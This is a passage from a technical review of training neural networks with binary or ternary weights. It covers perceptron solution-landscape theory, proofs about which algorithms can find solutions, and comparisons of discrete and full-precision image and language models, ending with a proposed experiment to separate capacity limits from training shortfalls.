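The objective itself favours regions dense with solutions. When the means have size 0.9, about 5 per cent of the weights in each draw take their less likely sign. L can be high only if most of these draws still classify the patterns correctly, which is not true around an isolated solution. By the time the distribution is narrow enough for an isolated solution to score well, training has already settled in a region with many solutions.

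Baldassi and colleagues supported this explanation with a replica calculation at a density of 0.55. They counted the solutions at each distance from the rounded setting while holding the average of mᵢ² at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. As the average rose, the gap between the rounded setting and the nearest solutions vanished, leaving exponentially many solutions at every small distance. For a typical real-valued solution rounded to ±1, the gap remained. Training with random weights therefore leads to a region that rounding once at the end would usually miss.

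The details of the gradient step mattered little. Using random samples of the patterns worked just as well, as did updating the inverse hyperbolic tangent of mᵢ instead of mᵢ itself. The success must therefore come mostly from the objective.

### Two-level training on the same problem

Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, included the two-level scheme in a comparison on neurons with 1,000 weights. They ran three methods:

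- BinaryNet, the two-level method, with a learning rate of 1 and up to 20,000 steps on the full set of patterns.
- The hidden-integer rule from 2007, with up to 1,000 iterations and its reinforcement of barely correct answers applied 30 per cent of the time.
- Focusing belief propagation, which links ten copies of the neuron and gradually pulls them together, so that it favours places where many solutions lie close to one another.

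A repeat of the comparison used negative margins, which let each total fall below zero by a set amount and so make room for more patterns. None of the methods passed the local entropy transition at any margin. Focusing belief propagation got closest and stopped finding solutions almost exactly at the transition. BinaryNet also found solutions, so it can solve a discrete problem even though it measures its slopes at one point and applies them at another. But the neurons were small and the patterns few enough to process together, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of noisy gradients.

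### The overlap gap property

Physicists attribute the failure of algorithms at high densities to the break-up of dense regions. Mathematicians have proved related limits using the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, this property means that no two solutions are separated by a distance in a certain intermediate range.

The property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly. The argument runs as follows:

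1. Take two unrelated sets of patterns and turn one gradually into the other.
2. Run the algorithm at every stage. Because it is stable, its output moves only a short distance between stages.
3. The final output is far from the first one, because the two sets of patterns have nothing in common.
4. Somewhere along the way, the distance from the first output must have fallen within the forbidden range. That is impossible if both outputs are solutions, so the algorithm must fail at some stage.

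This works only if the gap also holds between solutions for different stages. Stronger versions forbid groups of m solutions in which every pairwise distance falls within the range. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gap appears at lower densities as m grows, so larger groups give tighter limits on algorithms.

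*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) proves such a gap for the symmetric variant. When the limit κ on the totals is small, solutions exist up to a density of about 1/log₂(1/κ), but the best known algorithm works only up to a constant times κ². For κ = 0.01, the capacity is about 0.14, whereas κ² is 0.0001. Stable algorithms provably fail once the density exceeds a constant times κ² · log₂(1/κ), so this barrier accounts for nearly all of the gap. Benedetti and colleagues report a later proof that extends the barrier to all efficient algorithms, if a standard problem about finding short vectors in lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe.

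Gamarnik and colleagues also point out a weakness in the cluster explanation. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that the symmetric variant has large connected clusters of solutions at every density below the capacity, including densities where all known algorithms fail. The existence of a cluster is therefore not enough, because an algorithm must also be able to reach it.

For the original model at zero margin, an approximate replica calculation predicts an overlap gap above a density of about 0.748. A problem with an overlap gap is not always hard. Some systems of linear equations over zeros and ones have disconnected solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Stojnic also cites a shortest-path problem that has an overlap gap but can be solved efficiently.

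### Proofs that algorithms avoid isolated solutions

The cluster explanation also requires that algorithms cannot find isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves two such limits for stable algorithms in the original model. At any constraint density, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. A stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one.

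In their proof, Gong and colleagues change the patterns slightly and examine the neighbourhood of the algorithm's output. If the algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, that neighbourhood would have to contain exactly one solution after the change. They show that the number of solutions there cannot be that predictable. The limit of 0.842 is the success probability s at which two bounds in the proof are equal: 2s²/9 = 1 − s.

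The theorem therefore does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds an isolated solution 80 per cent of the time. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, argue that choosing better constants in the same proof could not close this gap. They proved a stronger result for a different class, online algorithms, which process the weights one at a time. For each weight, an online algorithm reads the corresponding input of every pattern and permanently fixes the weight's sign before reading the next inputs. The probability that it ends at an isolated solution approaches zero as N grows. This holds for both the original and the symmetric model, with no limit on the algorithm's memory or computing time.

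Li and Schoenbach's argument concerns the last few weights. If the final solution is isolated, only one choice of the remaining signs can complete it, so the algorithm must get every one right. But the remaining inputs are random and could have arrived in any order, so a successful algorithm would have to choose each sign almost as if that weight came next, without knowing about the others. They show that signs chosen this way rarely form a unique completion.

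### How many patterns a fast algorithm can provably fit

For years, the densities at which algorithms were proved to succeed were far below those reached in experiments. Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a method based on majority votes succeeds up to a density of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou later raised this to 0.1 with a different method. Jo and Lee have now found the exact limit for online algorithms, which lies between 0.327 and 0.367. Below that limit, the number of operations their algorithm needs is proportional to the number of weights times the number of patterns.

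A baseline for such an algorithm is a single majority vote, in which each weight takes the sign that most patterns favour. The patterns' totals then average √(2/(πα)) standard deviations above zero. At a density α of 0.327, this is 1.4 standard deviations, so about 8 per cent of the patterns are still misclassified.

An online algorithm can do better by favouring the patterns whose totals are falling behind. However, one sign can only do so much for all the patterns together, and the average squared push per pattern cannot exceed 2/(πα). Jo and Lee proved that, for large N, the problem is equivalent to steering a randomly wandering particle so that it always finishes above zero. If E is the smallest limit on the average squared push that makes this possible, the highest density an online algorithm can handle is

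α = 2/(πE)

They showed with computer assistance that E lies between 1.736 and 1.944, which gives the two densities above. By the theorem of Li and Schoenbach, the solutions their algorithm finds are almost never isolated.

The table compares these proofs with the experiments and predictions for the original model at zero margin:

| Constraint density | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's method succeeds below this | Proof |
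| 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's method succeeds up to this | Proof |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm succeeds below this | Proof |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm succeeds reliably above this | Proof |
| 0.63 | Limit of gradient descent on probabilities | Experiment |
| 0.69 | Limit of hidden-integer rules | Experiment |
| 0.74 | Limit of belief propagation with reinforcement | Experiment |
| 0.75–0.77 | Limit of the best algorithms | Experiment |
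| 0.77–0.78 | Dense regions break up | Physics calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Proof |

Online algorithms are at a disadvantage because they can never revise a weight, so the gap between 0.367 and 0.77 does not mean that the experiments are wrong. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) analysed algorithms that may revise their weights but whose output can change at most in proportion to a change in the data. This class includes many gradient-based methods. They determined exactly how well such algorithms can maximise a continuous score of the totals. Li and Schoenbach expect the corresponding method to beat the online limit on the binary perceptron, but confirming this requires further work, including a difficult numerical calculation.

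Stojnic estimated the limit for all efficient algorithms at about 0.776. His sequence of increasingly refined approximations gives the capacity of 0.833 at the second level and settles near 0.776 by the fifth. This value is close to the point where the dense regions are predicted to break up, but the link between the higher levels and what algorithms can do is a conjecture.

None of the theorems covers the two-level scheme itself. The scheme is not an online algorithm, because it can revise every weight at every step. It may be stable, but a tiny change in the patterns can flip a weight whose latent value is close to zero, so proving stability would require showing that such flips remain few. If they do remain few, the theorem of Gong and colleagues would imply that wherever the scheme reliably finds solutions, those solutions are almost never isolated.

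### From random patterns to real data

The labels in this model are random, so the neuron can only memorise them. If a teacher neuron supplies the labels instead, accuracy on new patterns measures how well the trained neuron has learned the teacher's rule. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural networks* that solutions in dense regions generalise better than isolated ones in this setting. A plausible reason is that the best possible prediction averages over all the solutions, and a solution in the middle of a dense region behaves much like the average of its neighbours.

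Dense regions also occur in networks of more than one neuron. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) cites calculations for networks with one or two layers of real-valued weights, in which rare wide minima coexist with far more numerous narrow ones. Researchers have found related patterns in deep networks by measuring how flat the loss is around trained weights. Baldassi and colleagues also extended their 2017 training method to a network with three hidden layers, binary weights and binary activations, and reached a test error of about 1.7 per cent on handwritten digits.

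However, the isolation of typical solutions depends on the weights being discrete. The 2023 comparison also covered a neuron with real-valued weights, whose landscape is non-convex too because its margin is negative. Its typical solutions always had others nearby. The wide regions still broke up as the density rose, but the algorithms kept finding solutions beyond that point, apparently up to the capacity. Baldassi and colleagues expect the difference between discrete and real-valued weights to be smaller in deep networks, but have not shown this.

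The specific densities do not transfer to language models. BitNet b1.58 2B4T was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, far more than any binary or ternary network could memorise if the tokens were random. But text has regularities that a model can use, and a language model does not have to predict every token correctly. A practical network can therefore be useful even when no setting of its weights fits all the data, and the theorems about exact solutions do not cover that case.

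The capacity and the theorems apply in the limit of very many weights, but experiments use a finite number. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) notes that the highest density at which one local search method works falls as the number of weights grows. An algorithm that succeeds on a neuron with 1,000 weights may therefore fail at the same density on one with a million.

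## How close trained discrete networks come to real-valued ones

Researchers know the capacity of the binary perceptron, but not that of a practical image classifier or language model with discrete weights. For these, they compare a discrete network with a full-precision network of the same design and report the gap in performance. That gap is now small in some tests, but researchers can't determine its cause from its size alone.

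### What a gap can mean

A discrete network may do worse because no allowed setting of its weights is as good as the full-precision solution, or because a good setting exists and training missed it. With all losses measured on the training data, the gap splits into two parts:

gap = (loss reached − lowest discrete loss) + (lowest discrete loss − full-precision loss)

The first bracket is the loss added by imperfect training, and the second is the loss added by limited capacity. In the one-weight example, full-precision training reaches a loss of 0, the better allowed value has a loss of 0.245, and the two-level scheme averages 0.455. Limited capacity therefore accounts for 0.245 of the gap and imperfect training for 0.21.

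Nobody can compute the lowest loss a large discrete network can reach, but finding better discrete values for a trained network's parameters shows that training fell short by at least the difference in loss. Nagel and colleagues did this for the oscillating weights of a trained classifier. Researchers can also construct a task that has a perfect discrete solution by using another discrete network to generate the answers, so any remaining error comes from training.

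Enlarging a discrete network until it matches a real-valued one does not show whether the original gap came from limited capacity or from training that failed to find good weights. The extra weights add capacity, but they may also make good settings easier to find.

Restricting the weights can also reduce overfitting, so a discrete network may fit its training data worse than a real-valued one and still do better on new data. Many papers report only accuracy on new data, which reflects all three effects together.

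### Early results in image recognition

The first results looked better than anyone would expect from one bit per weight. Courbariaux and colleagues measured these test errors for *BinaryConnect* on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN):

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.30% | 10.64% | 2.44% |
| Binary weights, deterministic | 1.29% | 9.90% | 2.30% |
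| Binary draws in training, real weights afterwards | 1.18% | 8.27% | 2.15% |
| Full precision with dropout | 1.01% | not tested | not tested |

Only the second row describes networks that ran on binary weights. They matched or slightly beat full-precision networks on all three tasks, although binary weights slowed training and clearly raised the training loss on CIFAR-10. Courbariaux and colleagues concluded that the binary restriction acts as a regulariser, which means it reduces overfitting.

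The full-precision networks in the first row had no regulariser of their own. When Courbariaux and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, the full-precision network beat both binary versions on MNIST. They also trained on CIFAR-10 without the usual shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, which also reduce overfitting. In later CIFAR-10 tests by Bai and colleagues, the full-precision baseline was stronger and beat *BinaryConnect*. The early advantage of binary weights therefore probably came from weak baselines.

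Networks whose weights and activations were both binary did worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, three such networks trained by Helwegen and colleagues reached at most 57 per cent accuracy. Shayer and colleagues made only the weights binary and reached 60 per cent, within ten points of full precision. These networks differ in design, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much binary activations reduce accuracy.

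### How many examples a binary network can fit

A more direct test is to increase the amount of training data until the network can no longer fit all of it. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, did this for three fully connected networks with binary weights. They trained each with BinaryNet, the two-level method, for 200 passes through the data, and repeated the training from 15 or 20 random starts. The table gives the largest number of images at which the average training error was still exactly zero, so that every run had fitted every image:

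| Data | Hidden layers | Binary weights (approximate) | Images fitted | Weights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | two of 101 units | 90,000 | 1,521 | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | two of 201 units | 200,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | three of 501 units | 2 million | 8,643 | 240 |

These limits are far below the theoretical ones. A binary perceptron can learn more than 0.6 random patterns per weight, but the MNIST network fitted only about 0.017 images per weight. A calculation in the same paper, for networks with one wide hidden layer and random patterns, predicts that the dense regions of solutions break up at about 0.77 patterns per weight with ReLU activations and 0.56 with binary ones. The comparison is rough, because images are not random patterns and many pixels at the edges of the digit images are always blank, which makes their weights useless. Still,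 a shortage of weights can hardly explain why a network with 200,000 of them could not reliably fit more than 100 pictures of clothing. The limit of 200 passes and the requirement of no errors in any run are more likely reasons.

Baldassi and colleagues then compared the solutions found from different random starts at these limits, where training began to fail. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, or with the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit reversed, so the group matched up the units of each pair of networks before comparing weights. The solutions were still far apart, so many different solutions existed at these limits.

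They also flipped a random fraction of each solution's weights and counted the training errors. For an isolated solution of the binary perceptron, errors rise fastest at the start, roughly with the square root of the number of flips. Here the errors rose slowly at first and then faster, as they do in a flat region. In the binary perceptron, the best algorithms fail at about the density where the dense regions break up, before solutions run out. If the same holds in these deeper networks, training reached its limit before the networks reached their capacity.

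In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) compared solutions of different flatness, which they found using ordinary training, a variant that seeks flatter solutions, and a deliberately bad starting point that leads to sharper ones. Flatter solutions did better on new data and lay closer to each other. With few exceptions, the solutions could be connected by paths with a single bend, along which the network made at most a few errors. Results were qualitatively similar in networks with binary weights and activations. Flatness is therefore not peculiar to discrete training, and it cannot by itself explain a gap between discrete and real-valued networks.

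Baldassi and colleagues did not report how many images a full-precision network of the same shape would fit in 200 passes, so part of the limit may come from the design of the networks, which had no biases or normalisation layers.

Lucibello and colleagues trained identical binary networks with BinaryNet and with message passing, using the same data and batch size and 100 passes for each. Message passing tended to reach a lower training error, which is further evidence of missed solutions, since BinaryNet had not found the best settings of those networks. But the test errors were about the same, and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 BinaryNet did slightly better, with a test error of 30.0 per cent against 31.4 for belief propagation, a form of message passing.

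### A language model and its full-precision twin

Nargund and Shukla trained a full-precision copy of their ternary language model with the same 132-million-parameter design, the same children's stories and the same settings. These are the perplexities after 15 passes:

| Weights | Training text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.1 | 28.25 |
| Ternary | 55.7 | 58.42 |

The ternary model's perplexity differs much less between training text and new text than the full-precision model's does, which Nargund and Shukla interpret as regularisation. The full-precision model did overfit, but its perplexity on new text was still less than half that of the ternary model. *BinaryConnect* had a worse training loss but a better test error than its baseline, whereas the ternary model here was worse on both training text and new text.

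Most of the gap was already present on the training text, so the ternary model failed to fit data that the same design can fit with real weights. The cause is less clear, but using the same peak learning rate of 0.001 for both models may have held the ternary one back, since ternary training usually needs a much higher rate, as with BitNet. The amount of text is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 12.9 million tokens in some places and 60 million in another.

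### A lesson from models with 60,000 parameters

*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026) shows how much the results of comparing discrete and real-valued networks depend on the design of the comparison. An earlier project had reported that a ternary language model with about 60,000 parameters had 22 per cent lower perplexity than a full-precision Transformer of the same size. The ternary model used a "routed" design, in which each layer processes the text in three ways and mixes the results. Nobody had trained that design in full precision, and the project had tested only one Transformer shape.

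Veldanda trained both designs again, along with a simpler recurrent network and Transformers of several shapes, from one layer of width 52 to six layers of width 24. All had roughly the same number of parameters and learned from the same children's stories, one byte at a time. The study took 98 runs on a laptop, with three random starts for each main comparison. The table gives the loss per byte on held-out text:

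| Network | Full precision, 16 million bytes | Ternary, 16 million bytes | Full precision, 130 million bytes | Ternary, 130 million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 2.704 | 3.376 | 1.516 | 1.942 |
| Routed | 2.808 | 3.290 | 1.668 | 1.993 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 2.835 | 3.426 | 2.195 | 2.311 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 3.239 | 3.870 | 2.143 | 2.328 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 3.477 | 4.162 | not run | not run |

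After 16 million bytes, the ternary routed model had a 5 per cent lower loss than the six-layer full-precision Transformer, but a 16 per cent higher loss than the one-layer one. Whether the ternary model came out ahead therefore depended on the shape of the Transformer it was compared with. The best shape also changed with the amount of training, as the one-layer Transformer was the best of five shapes after 16 million bytes but the worst of the three that Veldanda tested after 130 million.

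With the longer training, the ternary routed model beat every full-precision Transformer in the table, but its loss was 19.5 per cent higher than that of the same design in full precision. Only the second comparison measures how much ternary weights raise the loss, because the first also reflects the difference in design.

The learning rate reversed another conclusion. Veldanda spent 90 per cent of the longer budget on full-precision training and the last 10 per cent on ternary training, and compared the result with ternary training from scratch:

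| Network | Ternary from scratch | 90/10 split, final rate 0.0001 | 90/10 split, final rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed | 1.993 | 2.299 | 1.900 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 2.311 | 2.475 | 2.262 |

The split looks clearly worse at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is normal for adapting a trained model, but it is better at 0.003, ten times the peak rate of the full-precision stage. The loss was still falling as the rate reached the highest value Veldanda tried, so an even higher rate might do better.

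These runs also help separate the two causes of the gap, though Veldanda did not design them to. The split and the from-scratch training end with the same ternary network and use the same amount of text, but the split finds a setting with a lower loss. Each run used less than a tenth of the available text, so the models could not memorise repeated passages, and the loss on held-out text is a fair substitute for the training loss. The split closed 0.093 of the 0.325 gap for the routed model and 0.049 of the 0.116 gap for the Transformer, so imperfect training accounted for at least 29 per cent of the first gap and 42 per cent of the second. The rest could come from either cause.

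Veldanda did not tune the learning rate for ternary training from scratch, so with a better rate that method might do as well as the split. Even then, the lower limits on what training had missed would still hold. All the results come from one model size and one kind of text.

### Whether the gap shrinks with size or training

Larger discrete networks usually come closer to the accuracy of their full-precision versions. When Jin and colleagues used PARQ to train image Transformers with binary weights, the smallest lost 19 percentage points of accuracy, the middle one lost 9 and the largest lost 2.

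*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) is based on 268 language-model training runs, mainly with 4-bit weights and activations. The extra loss caused by quantisation fell as the models grew, but rose with the number of training tokens and the number of weights sharing one scale. As training tokens increased, the part due to the weights grew faster than the part due to the activations, and with enough tokens it became larger.

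Veldanda found the opposite trend for ternary Transformers. The extra loss of the one-layer model fell from 20.9 to 5.3 per cent as the training text grew from 16 to 130 million bytes. In the routed and recurrent models, the extra loss did not shrink and ended at 19.5 and 28.1 per cent.

Earlier studies of larger models also disagree about the effect of longer training, according to Veldanda's account of them:

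- ParetoQ (Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered weights of 1 to 4 bits in models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. Models with 2 bits or fewer needed more tokens before they stopped improving. Spending about 90 per cent of the training in full precision gave better results than low-bit training from scratch.
- Spectra 1.1 (Vaidhya and colleagues, 2025) found that ternary language models gain more from extra data than from extra parameters.
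- Thomassen (2026) made 720 runs with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights on Transformers of 3 to 350 million parameters. The extra loss at 6 bits grew with longer training.

Both trends may be real, with the gap shrinking early in training and growing later. A discrete network's latent weights need many steps to cross their thresholds, so the network lags at first and then catches up. Veldanda's shorter runs had only 245 steps, and the longer ones had 1,991. As training data increases further, each weight may have to store more information, and weights with few possible values would reach their capacity first. To test this explanation, researchers would have to follow the same models through both stages, with a learning rate tuned for each precision.

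Veldanda's results do not show whether the type of network affects how much ternary weights raise the loss. The Transformers kept between 11 and 22 per cent of their parameters in full precision, compared with about 2 per cent for the other networks, so a smaller share of each Transformer was made ternary. The routed and recurrent models also reached much lower losses, and a network that has learned finer detail may lose more of it when its weights become coarse. After 16 million bytes, when the routed model and the one-layer Transformer had similar full-precision losses, ternary weights raised their losses by similar amounts, 17.2 and 20.9 per cent.

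BitNet b1.58 2B4T shows that ternary training works at a much larger scale. But its developers compared it with other companies' full-precision models, which were trained on different data, so although the comparison can help users choose a model, it can't measure how much performance is lost by using ternary weights.

### Ternary versions of a large released model

In 2026 the company PrismML released discrete versions of existing 27-billion-parameter language models. Each has the same architecture as its full-precision original, so the comparison is more direct than for BitNet. All the figures below are PrismML's own.

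The first release, in July, was based on Qwen3.6 27B. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the model's information page, compares it with ordinary compressed versions of the same original, using the average score on 15 tests:

| Version | Bits per weight | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 |
| Ordinary "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 |
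| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.49 |
| Binary Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.11 |

The ternary version kept 94.6 per cent of the original score and the binary version 89.5 per cent. Both scored higher than the ordinary 2-bit version, although they are smaller. The ternary version's size of 5.9 GB assumes ideal packing. Current software stores each ternary weight in 2 bits, so the model takes up about 7.2 GB.

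In PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the ternary model lost more on tasks with images than in mathematics. It scored 65.2 on image tasks, against 72.6 for the original, and 93.4 in mathematics, against 95.3. The ordinary 2-bit version was more uneven. It scored 88.9 on a test of general knowledge but 57.5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where the original scored 93.3.

In September PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, based on the newer Qwen3.8 27B and again 5.9 GB in size. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports an average score of 83.9, which is 98.2 per cent of the original's 85.4. The ternary model falls 16.1 points short of a perfect score and the original 14.6, so the ternary model loses about 10 per cent more points. The rise from 94.6 to 98.2 per cent is not a clean measure of progress, because both the original model and the set of tests changed. Qwen3.6 27B, for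 example, averages 85.07 on the first set and 83.6 on the second.

The average also hid a serious weakness. In November PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* added tests of long tasks, in which the model has to repair software or operate applications over many steps:

| Test | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 0 | 27 | 30.1 |
| AppWorld | 51.2 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
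| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.8 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 57.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| τ³-Bench | 69.1 | 73.9 | 72.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 87.6 |

Bonsai 2 kept about 96 per cent of the original model's score on LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, but only 55 per cent on AppWorld and none of it on DeepSWE. Small errors can add up over a long task, so a score on short questions may be a poor predictor of how the model will do as an agent.

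Bonsai 2.5 was made from the same original model as Bonsai 2 and is the same size, yet it recovered most of the loss on AppWorld and DeepSWE. Better ternary weights for these tasks therefore existed at that size, and PrismML had not found them in September. This is the same kind of evidence as Veldanda's improved recipe, from a model about 450,000 times larger. But PrismML worked specifically on long sequences of tool calls for Bonsai 2.5. The original model might also have improved with the same extra work, so the remaining difference doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using ternary weights.

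PrismML describes the weight format and the scores in its announcements, but not how it found the weights. It refers readers to technical papers for details of the compression. PrismML's *Technical references* lists a paper on the first 27-billion-parameter models that covers their "training approach". However, PrismML calls its ternary architecture proprietary in a press release. The announcements and scores alone therefore give no reason to prefer one training method, such as the two-level scheme, over another.

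In fair comparisons, which use the same network, data and amount of training, the differences between published methods are mostly small, for example between the STE and the methods that tighten the constraint gradually. In tests by Li, Ma and Cui at very low precision, having the quantiser in the training loop made a larger difference.

### An experiment that could separate the two causes

A large-scale test could give a ternary language model a task that ternary weights can certainly solve. It would go as follows:

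1. Take a trained ternary language model as the teacher, and record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token on a large collection of text.
2. Train a new ternary model of the same design, from random weights, to reproduce those probabilities.
3. Train a full-precision model of the same design on the same task, with the same handling of activations and the same number of tokens.
4. Train another ternary and another full-precision model to predict the text itself, again with equal budgets.

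The teacher's weights solve the first task perfectly, and the full-precision model could use them too, because −1, 0 and +1 are real numbers. Both models therefore have enough capacity for this task, and any gap between them comes from training. If the gap on ordinary text is about the same, training is probably the main problem there too, but if it is much larger, limited capacity becomes the more likely explanation.

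The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each precision, and both models would have to keep the same layers in full precision. Repeating the test at three or more sizes, such as 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters, would show which part of the gap shrinks as models grow. The measure of success should be how closely the outputs match, because a perfect copy could have its hidden units in a different order.

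One weakness is that the teacher's weights come from a training method, so they may lie in a region that such methods reach easily. The best ternary weights for ordinary text might be harder to reach. Using teachers from different sources would help, such as one trained from scratch and one converted from a full-precision model. Experimenters could also start the new ternary model from the teacher's weights with 1, 5 or 20 per cent of them scrambled, to see how far from the original weights training can start and still recover them.

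For ordinary text, researchers could keep the network and data fixed and vary only the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and the split between full-precision and ternary training. The lowest training loss from these runs would set a firmer limit on how much of the gap with real-valued networks can come from capacity.
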